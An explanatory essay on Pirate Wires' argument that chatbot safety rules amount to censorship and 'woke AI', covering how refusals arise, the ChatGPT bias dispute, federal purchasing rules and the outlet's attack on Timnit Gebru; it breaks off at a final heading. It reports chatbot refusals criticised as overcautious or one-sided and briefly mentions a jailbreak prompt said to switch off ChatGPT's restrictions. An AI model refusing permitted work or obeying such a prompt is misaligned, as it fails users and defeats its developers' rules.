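# Pirate Wires on AI safety as censorship and "woke AI"

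## Pirate Wires and the different things called "safety"

Pirate Wires is an American media company that covers technology, politics and culture. Its editor-in-chief, the writer and conservative commentator Mike Solana, founded it in 2020. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about ten weeks Pirate Wires writers were describing the limits on its answers as censorship, of the same kind they had been criticising on social media for years. They have also attacked AI bias researchers, whom they regard as political activists. Both complaints are part of a wider one about "woke AI", a label critics use for AI systems they believe reflect progressive political values.

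People on every side of this dispute use "safety" to mean at least four kinds of work. A person can sensibly oppose one and support another, so it helps to distinguish them before judging Pirate Wires' case.

### The outlet and its backers

Pirate Wires began as a newsletter with a companion podcast. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana (2024) dates its start to the summer of 2020, when, he says, it was hard to speak freely "without a bunch of people coming for your job". He raised a round of financing around the turn of 2023 and has since hired a staff of writers. The outlet is behind a paywall and has more than 100,000 subscribers.

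Pirate Wires covered censorship from the beginning. Solana writes that from his first summer of publishing he covered the "misinformation" policing of social media, including the ties between journalists, activist employees inside technology companies, and the state. In *About Us*, the outlet's statement of purpose, he names "draconian political censorship" as one of the troubles of the modern internet, alongside an unmanageable flood of bad information, which is the problem moderators say they are working on. RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024) carries the opening of Christopher Beam's Atlantic profile of Solana, which lists among his opinions the view that labelling things "misinformation" is an excuse to stifle speech. A Business Insider passage in Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024) names some of the outlet's targets: the public health official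 Anthony Fauci, diversity activists at Google, and Katherine Maher, the head of the broadcaster NPR. So when ChatGPT arrived, Pirate Wires already had an account of who suppresses speech in technology and why, which explains how quickly it took up the subject but not whether the account fits chatbots.

Solana is also chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of the investor Peter Thiel, and both the firm and Thiel helped pay for the early newsletter. Founders Fund has invested widely in AI. In April 2024, the portfolio list on its website included OpenAI, DeepMind, the defence companies Palantir and Anduril, the coding-agent company Cognition, and Scale, which sells the labelled data and human ratings that developers use to train AI. Some of the listed companies have since changed owners, so the list doesn't prove that the firm still holds stakes in them. Anthropic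 (2026), the maker of the chatbot Claude, named Founders Fund as a co-leader of a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Hornstein reports in *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril* that the firm has also increased its stake in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

This is a real conflict of interest, but it could bias coverage in more than one direction. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana defends Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale, against critical articles in TechCrunch, and Scale is on his employer's list. But OpenAI, which wrote the chatbot rules that Pirate Wires attacked, is also on the list. An investor in AI might want fewer outside limits on the industry, but it has no obvious reason to want its own companies accused of political bias. Beam raised the question of Silicon Valley money in his profile, and Solana maintained that Pirate Wires is independent.

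### Four kinds of work

"Trust and safety" is online platforms' name for the teams that write and enforce rules on what users may post. Their daily work is content moderation, which means removing, hiding or limiting posts and suspending accounts. Much of this work deals with fraud, threats, harassment and the sexual abuse of children, and causes little political argument. The political dispute is over "misinformation", which platforms policed much more strictly from 2020, during the pandemic and a disputed American election. Yoel Roth led trust and safety at Twitter. In *Sex and Robots*, a news digest from February 2023, Solana calls Roth's department a "team of censors".

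Companies that build chatbots set rules for them through written policies, training and filters, which together determine what a chatbot will refuse and how it answers the rest. The companies don't want their chatbots to give instructions for crimes or weapons, or to abuse users or the groups users ask about. They also fear embarrassment, with reason. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day it was posting that "Hitler was right". The makers of Luda, a Korean chatbot, had to shut it down in 2021 after it made racist and homophobic remarks. According to dot.LA, some of OpenAI's limits are a direct response to such failures. Moderators act on what users write, whereas chatbot rules apply to what the company's own product writes back. Much of the dispute is over whether "censorship" is the right word for both.

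AI ethics research deals with harms AI causes now, such as systems that work worse for some groups than for others, poor conditions for the workers who label data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Academics, non-profit institutes and some teams inside AI companies do this research. They mostly produce papers, audits and recommendations, which don't change a chatbot unless a company acts on them. An audit might measure whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes on dark skin than on light.

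Existential-risk work starts from a different worry, that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. People in the field work at AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, where they write theoretical arguments, test whether models deceive their overseers or resist correction, and propose limits on how developers build the most capable systems. Whether a chatbot will praise one president and not another hardly matters to them, except as a sign that developers cannot yet control in detail what their models do.

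The four overlap in practice. Companies turn findings about bias into rules for chatbots, and some people have worked in more than one of these fields. Writers blur them further. Matthew Gault, a technology writer at Vice, wrote in January 2023 that documented bias against minorities had "given rise to the field of AI safety". That treats existential-risk work as part of AI ethics, and many people in both fields would object. A few weeks later, Solana's digest glossed ChatGPT's "safety" protocols, in a single bracketed word, as censorship. It also used "safety" in the everyday sense, for the protection of OpenAI's staff from angry members of the public.

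### How a chatbot comes to refuse or lean

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The developer runs it through an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. For GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI gave 60% of the weight in training to material crawled from the internet, 22% to a curated selection of web content, 16% to books and 3% to Wikipedia, according to OpenAI's description as reported in Brookings' *The politics of AI* (the figures are rounded).

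A model trained this way picks up opinions along with grammar. If most of the writing about a policy approves of it, the model is more likely to produce approving text, even if nobody at the company intended that. The researcher David Rozado, who gave ChatGPT a set of political questionnaires in its first week, thought this was the most probable source of the liberal answers he got. In a passage quoted by UnHerd, he pointed to an "expected overrepresentation of establishment sources of information" in the training text. This was a conjecture, because he had tested only the finished chatbot, which OpenAI had modified considerably after this stage of training.

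OpenAI had trained the chatbot using reinforcement learning from human feedback. A base model is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. So the developer pays people to write good answers and to compare answers the model has produced. A second program learns from those comparisons to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that this program scores highly.

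Raters work from written guidelines. OpenAI said in February 2023 that it told its reviewers not to favour any political group, and it called biases "bugs, not features", according to The Decoder. Political bias can still enter at this stage in several ways. The guidelines themselves may affect some political views more than others. In USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, says that ChatGPT's training steers it away from charged political topics and makes it careful about marginalised groups. An instruction to be careful about marginalised groups is neutral in form, but it affects some political arguments far more than others. Raters also rely on their own preferences where the guidelines leave room for judgement. Because the scoring program applies what it learned from raters to questions they never saw, a small preference can affect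 many answers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that he was "most nervous about" the raters' bias. Asked whether a company's employees could affect the bias of its system, he answered "One hundred percent". The Brookings commentators also suspected that human feedback mattered more than the training text, while Rozado guessed the opposite. Settling the disagreement would require putting the same questions to the base model and the finished chatbot, which neither Rozado nor the Brookings commentators had done.

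The last layer applies when someone uses the product. The company has usage policies, can place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, and can run separate programs that scan requests or replies and block some of them. The Brookings commentators show how superficial this layer can be. They asked ChatGPT whether Joe Biden was a good president and, separately, whether Donald Trump had been one. Both replies opened with a claim of neutrality, but only the reply about Biden went on to mention "notable accomplishments".

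A user who meets a refusal cannot easily tell which layer it came from. In January 2023 a writer for the conservative magazine National Review got replies from ChatGPT under headings such as "False Election Narrative Prohibited" and "Vaccine Misinformation Rejected". The headings resembled a censor's notices, and the writer took them as signs of a crackdown. The model probably wrote them from its training, as it did the rest of each reply, because each heading closely fitted the request. A separate filter would more likely have returned the same stock message each time.

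Only some of this is safety work. Gathering text is not, although developers remove some material beforehand for safety reasons. Human feedback is partly safety work, because the same raters who teach a chatbot to refuse a request for a bomb recipe also teach it to be clear, polite and useful. Filters and usage policies are nearly all safety work, in the sense of chatbot rules. The distinction matters when judging particular complaints. When Rozado offered ChatGPT the statement "The freer the market, the freer the people", it answered "Disagree". It is hard to think of a safety rule that would require that answer, and removing every filter might well leave it unchanged. However, a rule is by far the most likely cause of ChatGPT's refusal to produce a racial slur.

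### The quarrel over "woke" ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it within about a week. Elon Musk had bought Twitter a month earlier, and in December journalists began to publish the Twitter Files, internal documents about the site's moderation decisions that Musk had given them. Conservatives were therefore reading about suppressed posts in the same weeks they first tried the chatbot.

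Rozado posted his results on 5 December. One of his questionnaires placed ChatGPT among "establishment liberals". A writer for UnHerd, a British opinion site, followed up by asking it about current cultural disputes. ChatGPT's answers firmly supported the statement that "trans women are women" and dismissed the theory that the coronavirus had leaked from a laboratory. That month Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, tweeted that training AI to be "woke" amounted to teaching it to lie, and called the consequences "deadly", according to Fortune (2023).

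The complaint reached a wide public in January with National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, which compared ChatGPT's responses to matched pairs of story requests. ChatGPT declined to write a story in which Trump beats Biden in 2020, on the grounds that it had not happened, but readily described Hillary Clinton beating Trump, which had not happened either. It would not write that Trump had lost the election because of fraud, but it wrote a long account of how voter suppression had kept Stacey Abrams from becoming governor of Georgia. It refused to write a story about Biden's corruption but wrote one about Trump's. The article objected to the double standard. It did not defend the claims that ChatGPT had refused to write up, and said outright that some were wrong. It also made a comparison that Pirate Wires would take up, saying that the crackdowns on "misinformation" across technology platforms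 now seemed to be a feature of ChatGPT too.

Gault's article in Vice was a reply to this one. He made light of the charge, but also explained that ethics researchers try to keep AI systems from harming large numbers of people, and that this "means blocking some outputs". In a follow-up the same month, the National Review writer argued that Gault had conceded the point with that sentence and was merely pleased about it. The writer cited Pew polling in which 60% of Americans said in May 2022 that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, up from 54% in 2017, and complained that ChatGPT treated the question as closed. He accepted that no AI system can be neutral about values, but wanted an open, democratic argument about which values to build in.

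By this stage the two men disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Both thought people had deliberately shaped the chatbot's answers. Gault thought those people were protecting minorities from a known defect in the technology, while his opponent thought they were taking one side in an ongoing political argument and treating the other side's views as unacceptable.

The criticism was loudest in February, when users shared screenshots of ChatGPT declining to write a poem praising Trump but writing one for Biden. Musk called this "a serious concern", and Altman responded by admitting "shortcomings around bias". In another popular example, the chatbot refused to use a racial slur even to prevent a hypothetical nuclear explosion. Musk commented "Concerning", according to The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation,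 a conservative research institute, was more measured when he spoke to USA Today. He agreed that perfect neutrality was impossible but thought OpenAI had "overcorrected", and he asked what would happen if chatbots replaced Google and Wikipedia as the place people look things up.

Pirate Wires joined the dispute in the second week of February, when it published Solana's digest and a report by his colleague Brandon Scott Gorrell on a prompt that supposedly turned off ChatGPT's restrictions. The dispute had already begun, and people were already making the comparison with social media. Solana, who had been writing about platform moderators for two and a half years, added a demand that the public be told who was setting the values of these systems.

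On 28 February Musk posted a cartoon in which "based A.I." frightens off "woke A.I." ("based" is approving slang for not caring about polite opinion). The same day, *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023) relayed a report that Musk was planning a competitor to OpenAI. Jonathan Greenblatt, an unlikely ally of Pirate Wires who runs the Anti-Defamation League, a group that has long pressed platforms to remove hate speech, told Fortune that the public and regulators should be asking what data the companies train on and who the engineers are.

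## The case that chatbot rules are censorship

Solana made his case in a few paragraphs of *Sex and Robots*, the news digest of February 2023. He wrote it as commentary on that week's stories and left several steps for readers to fill in. Set out in order, Solana's argument goes like this:

1. Moderation at Twitter was political censorship, and a small handful of executives made most of the big decisions.
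2. The most popular chatbots show an "obvious and abundant left-wing bias".
3. The values of people working on AI "will determine the way it thinks".
4. Much of the future world will rest on a few powerful AI systems, so those values will also limit how everyone else is "permitted to think".
5. The public may therefore ask who these people are and what they believe.

Solana concludes that questions about the staff are "rational" and that changing the world brings some responsibility, which is milder than the language around it. He doesn't ask OpenAI to drop its rules or the government to rewrite them. His conclusion doesn't depend on the first two steps of his argument. If a few employees will have so much influence, the public has reason to question them whatever their politics and whatever Twitter did. The first two steps explain why Solana expects the influence to be partisan and why he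 described ChatGPT's "safety" protocols as censorship.

The third step is too strong, since a model can pick up opinions from its training text that none of the staff hold. For the second step, Solana relied on links to a report about research and to the right-wing commentator Mike Cernovich. He portrayed his opponents as a single camp of left-wing reporters who seized on "rare counterexamples" and demanded more censorship. Measurement is needed to determine how far ChatGPT leaned and whether safety work was the cause.

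### Yoel Roth and the right to question staff

Solana was partly replying to Altman, who worried about the safety of his team. Solana compared OpenAI's staff with Yoel Roth, who had become a main topic of argument on Twitter in 2022. He wrote that Roth's decisions had "changed our lives" and asked why Roth was beyond criticism. Solana found it hard to care that people discussed Roth as aggressively as they discuss the San Francisco Board of Education. But he conceded that nobody in technology should feel unsafe, and that any attempt to make OpenAI's employees feel unsafe "must be addressed".

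Voters can elect and remove members of that school board, but nobody elected Roth. That supports Solana's demand for scrutiny, because the public had no other way to hold Roth accountable, but it also means he never volunteered to be treated like a politician.

In practice, criticism and intimidation have been hard to separate. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) collects replies from people in the profession, several of whom mentioned the harassment Roth suffered after he left Twitter. One described websites that exist to publish the personal details of people who speak out. A former worker at a large platform called the staff "cogs" and said critics should blame the executives above them. Solana's complaint about Twitter was about executives, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to it. It is a stronger objection to his wider demand to know what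 "people working on AI" think, since many of those people decide very little.

Fear also works against what Solana wants, because people who are afraid to discuss the rules they write will tell the public less about them. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader who replied to Platformer, said the work can only succeed behind the scenes, where staff interpret hard cases and argue for users. Solana sees the problem as decisions made out of sight by people nobody can question.

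### The premise about platforms

*Sex and Robots* gives no argument that moderation was political censorship. Pirate Wires published the fullest argument for that claim in August 2026, when it reprinted *The Closure of the Internet*, a long essay by the Substack writer Arctotherium (2026). In his introduction, Solana calls the moderators "thought police" who often went by "the Orwellian name 'trust and safety'". He thinks people have largely forgotten what happened.

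Arctotherium dates the change to 2015 and argues that, until then, the big platforms banned little except criminal activity such as stalking and child pornography, and institutions like the UN and the US State Department treated freedom online as an extension of freedom offline. The platforms then tightened their rules in two phases. Between 2015 and 2019, the years of the migrant crisis, the Brexit vote and Trump's first election, they built most of their moderation systems. They hired tens of thousands of moderators, developed software to find forbidden content, and adopted concepts such as "hate speech" and "misinformation" that they could define as broadly as they liked. From 2020 to 2022 they used these systems against opponents of pandemic measures and against mainstream conservatives. Arctotherium estimates that in total they suppressed or banned tens of millions of accounts and removed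 billions of posts.

Arctotherium also thinks atrocities led companies to crack down only when the press, governments and non-profit groups campaigned for it, though companies often presented a crackdown as a response to the atrocity itself. Amazon withdrew Confederate flag merchandise after the murder of black churchgoers in 2015, but no mass purge followed the murder of five Dallas police officers a year later.

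A few cases picked by the author can't establish a theory like that. The totals don't establish a political purpose either, because they don't separate fraudsters from dissidents. The essay is more persuasive in its narrower claim that platforms quickly adopted broad, vague rules under pressure from people outside the companies.

In *censorship industrial complex*, a running series on the technology policy site Techdirt, Mike Masnick rejects the claim that governments and companies took part in a vast collaboration to silence people for their views. He says he looked into the details and found almost nothing to support it. Masnick has himself criticised misinformation policing for years, along with politicians who pressure platforms. However, his reply addresses only collusion, and leaves open whether platforms treated conservatives unfairly on their own initiative.

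The courts have not settled the matter either. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states sued the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they couldn't prove the pressure had harmed them. The Court therefore did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

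Moderators dispute the motive that Solana and Arctotherium give them. Techdirt (2025) pointed out that a large share of trust and safety staff came from human rights and free speech work, and joined because they believed in the internet. If so, they were probably sincere, but a sincere moderator can still apply a vague rule more strictly to opinions she finds alarming.

### Andreessen's slippery slope

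Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the same comparison in a June 2023 essay for a16z, the firm's website. As a director of Meta, he had seen the moderation disputes firsthand. He wrote that people were transferring their worries about "hate speech" and "misinformation" directly from social media to AI.

Andreessen, unlike Solana, gives an account of how reasonable rules turn into censorship. He grants that there is "no absolutist free speech position", since every country bans some content and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company has built a system for restricting terrible material, officials and activists will demand that it restrict more and more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". Because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the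 world", he thinks this fight will matter far more than the one over social media.

Gordon (2023) noted in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen gave no example of an AI company's censorship going too far. Platforms have since loosened their rules, so ever-tighter restriction was evidently not inevitable. By July 2025, Platformer reported, Meta had stopped fact-checking political speech, X had restored the accounts of banned right-wing activists, and YouTube no longer removed false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Yet Meta changed course after politicians complained. This fits a weaker form of Andreessen's claim, that whoever holds power will try to influence how a company uses its means of restricting speech.

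Andreessen also muddled the vocabulary by writing that people worried about social harms use the term "AI alignment", while those who fear extinction use "AI safety". In the field, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and people who work on existential risk often use the word. A reader who accepted his definitions would think that research on keeping control of advanced AI was a project to police opinions.

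### Two articles that make other arguments

Pirate Wires does not make the censorship argument in all its AI coverage. In July 2023 it published John Luttig's essay *Hallucinations in AI*, about how self-interest distorts what people say about the technology. His examples include developers who lag behind the frontier and want a pause so they can catch up, and venture capitalists who need to believe in a market full of start-ups. Luttig, then an investor at Founders Fund, disclosed that the firm had stakes in Scale and in a large model developer.

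Luttig mentions censorship only in passing and plays it down. He lists "culture warriors who want a politically unbiased product" among the people with a reason to want open-source models to win. He writes that open-source models would have a better case if the big developers were abusing their power through extortionate prices or "extreme censorship", but he hadn't seen much of either. Solana, who had called the left-wing bias of chatbots obvious five months earlier, introduced the piece as "fantastic". A chatbot can be biased without being extremely censored, but the two articles leave very different impressions of how serious the problem was.

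Luttig does support another part of Solana's case. He expects a few closed models to take most of the market, as a few companies did in smartphones and operating systems. If he is right, Solana has good reason to worry about concentration even if current chatbots censor little.

In the second article, from March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, gave Pirate Wires (2026) his account of failed negotiations with Anthropic. He said he had inherited a contract with 25 pages of things the military couldn't do with Claude, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He wanted permission for every lawful use, but he said Anthropic preferred to consider exceptions one at a time. According to Michael, when they discussed hypersonic missiles, which might leave 90 seconds to react, Anthropic suggested that officials could call when they needed an exception.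 Anthropic has called this "patently false". It says that its technology isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance.

Michael's complaint is that a supplier should not decide how an army uses what it has bought. He used the word "censorship" only to say that his department doesn't want any. Michael and *Sex and Robots* both criticise a small group of company staff whose judgement binds everyone else (Michael called the circle around Anthropic's chief executive a "politburo"). But in *Sex and Robots* the people with a grievance are members of the public who want to know what shapes their information, whereas Michael represents a state that wants fewer limits on its own conduct, so a reader could easily accept either argument and reject the other.

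### Is a refusal like a deleted post?

The digest that contains Solana's argument also mentions an actual case of content moderation involving AI. The streaming site Twitch took down *Nothing, Forever*, an endless AI-generated episode of the comedy *Seinfeld*, for "transphobia" (the quotation marks are Solana's). This was moderation in the ordinary sense, even though a machine wrote the script, because a platform removed something that a creator wanted to show to an audience.

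A platform that deletes a post stops its author from reaching people who might have wanted to listen. But if ChatGPT declines to write a poem praising Trump, the user can still write and publish it, or ask a competitor's chatbot. OpenAI has only declined to produce something itself, much as a magazine declines to commission an article.

*Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the free speech group FIRE, helps both sides. It compares the engineers who build chatbots, and the people who prompt them, to writers, directors and journalists. If the engineers are like writers, their chatbots' refusals are editorial choices. But if the users are like writers too, a chatbot is also a tool for their work, and one that won't write certain opinions gets in their way. People who would never complain about a newspaper's politics would object to a word processor that wouldn't type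 some of their sentences.

Refusals are also easier to catch than most moderation. The user sees the refusal and can repeat the request, change the name in it and publish both results, as National Review did. When a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people, its author can't easily tell. A slanted answer is hard to catch too, because someone who asks about only one president and gets a flattering reply has nothing to compare it with. A chatbot company can have its product put an opinion into any answer, whereas a platform can promote only what its users have posted. This power is a serious concern, although "bias" or "propaganda" would describe it better than "censorship".

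Whether chatbot rules amount to censorship then depends largely on how many chatbots people can choose from. People stay on social networks because their friends are there, but a dissatisfied chatbot user has no such reason to stay. Solana's fourth step assumes that this freedom to leave won't last. If three or four companies answer most of the world's questions and refuse the same requests, switching between them achieves little. "Censorship" is a poor word for one company's refusal to write one poem. It would fit much better if a handful of companies all avoided a subject, and better still if a government had asked them to.

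### Objections from people who fear catastrophe

Some people who work on existential risk also dislike prudish chatbot refusals. They argue that when a company blocks a swear word or a famous face and calls it "AI safety", the public learns to associate the phrase with nagging and political bias, and then dismisses warnings about much larger dangers. Some also suspect that companies are mainly protecting themselves from lawsuits and embarrassment, and think the companies should admit it. Even Andreessen acknowledged the problem in a piece published by a16z, writing that the "original AI safety people" were frustrated by the term's change in meaning and that some had proposed calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

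They also object on technical grounds, because a filter can hide a harmful answer without changing the model that produced it, which makes the product look safer than it is. Pirate Wires presented the prompt that supposedly switched off ChatGPT's restrictions as a way around censorship, though Solana cautioned that nobody had yet shown such prompts to be real. To someone worried about losing control of AI, a working prompt of that kind would be evidence that developers can't reliably make a model follow any rule, including rules everybody wants.

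This objection doesn't apply to every restriction. A filter that stops a chatbot from sending threats to strangers does some good even if an expert can get past it. But the objection does suggest that companies should say which rules prevent serious harm and which protect the brand, which Pirate Wires' readers would presumably welcome.

### Who should set the rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order that turned the complaint about "woke AI" into government policy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two conditions. The first is "truth-seeking", which means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless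 the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

The order is narrower than its title suggests, since it covers purchasing and tells the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality condition by disclosing information such as the standing instructions they give a model, which is fairly close to what Solana had asked for. But the order also prejudges which ideas are suspect. Its one example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. At the signing, Trump asked all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal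 dollars* (2025).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, followed with detailed rules in December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for its usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask what kinds of output the filters block and request the results of tests with paired political prompts. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

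Agencies put this into contracts in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made it mandatory department policy in May. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft clause from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one point of dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some of the changes that industry groups wanted and set the language to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

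A government has to choose its software somehow, and buying a neutral product silences nobody, but threatening companies over their chatbots' answers is different. In the same month as the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly placed Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that this might break consumer protection law and called the answers "censorship targeted at our President". Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal officials violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to take down posts.

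Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an official cannot threaten a company with a consumer protection case to change how its product talks about the president. FIRE calls such pressure censorship of the developers. On this view, Bailey's letter was closer to censorship than ChatGPT's refusals were, because the state was trying to change what a private speaker produced. Evelyn Douek of Stanford doubted that the law would matter much in practice, since companies may find it easier to appease officials than to fight them.

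Purchasing rules can have a similar effect without any threat, because a developer that sells the same model to the government and the public has a reason to adjust it for both. Officials have also stretched the term "woke AI". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. One of the laws at issue was a California measure that Anthropic had backed, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Those protocols would give outsiders some of the information Solana wanted them to have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that several studies had found its models were not "uniquely politically biased".

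Under the federal order, vendors give the extra information about filters and bias tests to the agency that is buying, but the order doesn't require anyone to make it public. FIRE has proposed a law that would make federal officials disclose what they say to chatbot companies about content.

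## The attack on AI ethics research, and how it differs from the attack on "doomers"

In the first week of April 2023, Solana published articles about two people who want AI development to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer who has warned for about two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI and once co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Solana calls both zealots, but he has much less respect for Gebru. He thinks Yudkowsky has written about AI risk more cogently than almost anyone.

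Solana, in *Robots are Racist*, complains that the press has made Gebru its favourite authority on AI safety. He reduces her earlier work to the claims that AI uses a lot of energy, costs a lot, and is racist because it reflects people, who are all racist. He says her newer work smears anyone who wants to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human intellectual work) by tracing the idea back to eugenics. He accuses her of lying about what several well-known men want. He also asks why someone who says "we need to just stop" would attack an open letter calling for a pause, and decides that she resented the attention it got.

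He is right that Gebru has had a lot of admiring coverage, including honours from Fortune, Nature and TIME. But she would object to being the voice of "AI safety", a term she associates with people she opposes. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute she founded, links to an article in which she accuses the effective altruism movement of promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety.

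### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Solana's summary of the earlier work roughly follows *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether companies were making language models too big. The "parrot" is a program that strings likely words together without knowing what they mean.

The paper does object to the energy and money used to train large models. It cites one estimate that an elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year, and another that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 points cost $150,000 in computing. But its main concern is that the environmental harm falls on people who get little benefit from the models. People in Sudan and the Maldives suffer the floods, and hardly anyone was building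 large models in their languages.

Solana gets Bender and colleagues' argument about race wrong. They argue that text from the internet is a poor sample of what people think. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links that Reddit users had posted. In 2016, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI then filtered the web text for GPT-3 to resemble the GPT-2 collection. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training text than in the population. The surveys they cite don't establish this, because they measure who writes online, not what those people believe. Rozado guessed that the same kind of text overrepresented establishment sources.

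One argument in the paper could have come from a critic of content moderation. Another team had cleaned a large dataset by removing every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues object that this also suppresses online spaces that gay and transgender people built for themselves. They recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can properly document, so that outsiders can find out what went into a model. Solana also wants more openness from AI companies, but he doesn't mention this part of the paper.

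He could fairly call the paper political, since it uses the vocabulary of the academic left. It also argues that any product is "necessarily political" if it turns disputed norms, such as what counts as sexual harassment, into an algorithm. Solana had said something similar in February about the values of AI companies' staff.

### How Gebru left Google

Solana writes that Gebru resigned and is lying when she says Google fired her. The two sides agree on most of the events. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) recounts that in November 2020 a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after making sure her team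 would be stable.

Kacholia refused and told Gebru that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She also objected to Gebru's message telling colleagues that writing documents about diversity was pointless. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had accepted a resignation. But even Dean, in his email, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, described Gebru as offering to "work on an end date", which contradicts Solana's claim that her resignation was about to take effect.

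Vice reported that California law treats it as a firing when an employee gives a leaving date and the employer dismisses them immediately. Gebru had not yet named a date, so the rule may not fit her case exactly. Still, Google decided when she left and gave her conduct as a reason, so she has good grounds for saying she was fired and Solana is unjustified in calling that a lie.

Dean said that the team had given reviewers one day's notice of the paper instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's side says the paper had already passed internal review when product leaders and others objected. She publicly accused Google of "censorship and intimidation". Solana had described a chatbot's limits as censorship two months before he wrote about her. The word applies at least as well to a company ordering its own researchers to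 withdraw criticism of its technology, but Solana treats the episode as a joke.

### Bias that researchers have measured

*Robots are Racist* does not discuss the studies that made Gebru well known. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, including products from IBM and Microsoft. They used portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted the results by sex and skin tone. The programs made almost no mistakes on light-skinned men, but the worst of them was wrong about 35% of the time on dark-skinned women. According to Simonite, this seemed to be because the training photographs contained too many men and too many white people, and both IBM and Microsoft responded contritely.

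People can accept this result without sharing Gebru's politics, because whether the program correctly identifies a woman is a factual question. But the result is about photographs, so it can't show that a chatbot needs any particular rule.

Newer evidence suggests that training removes some kinds of bias from language models more easily than others. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues' *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) tested eight models that developers had already trained to behave well. Such models can pass tests that ask about prejudice directly. But the eight models showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when given word-association tasks adapted from psychology and choices between people from different groups. These tasks are artificial, and companies have since replaced the models, but the study counts against the idea that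 chatbot rules had already dealt with bias.

Research of this kind sometimes changes products. Simonite describes how Gebru's team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies assumed an engineer was a "he". A member of the team raised this privately with an engineer, and after a series of conversations the feature stopped using gendered pronouns. Solana might have cited this as an example of a few employees shaping everyone's software out of public view, although Gmail's users could still type whatever they liked.

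### From eugenics to AGI

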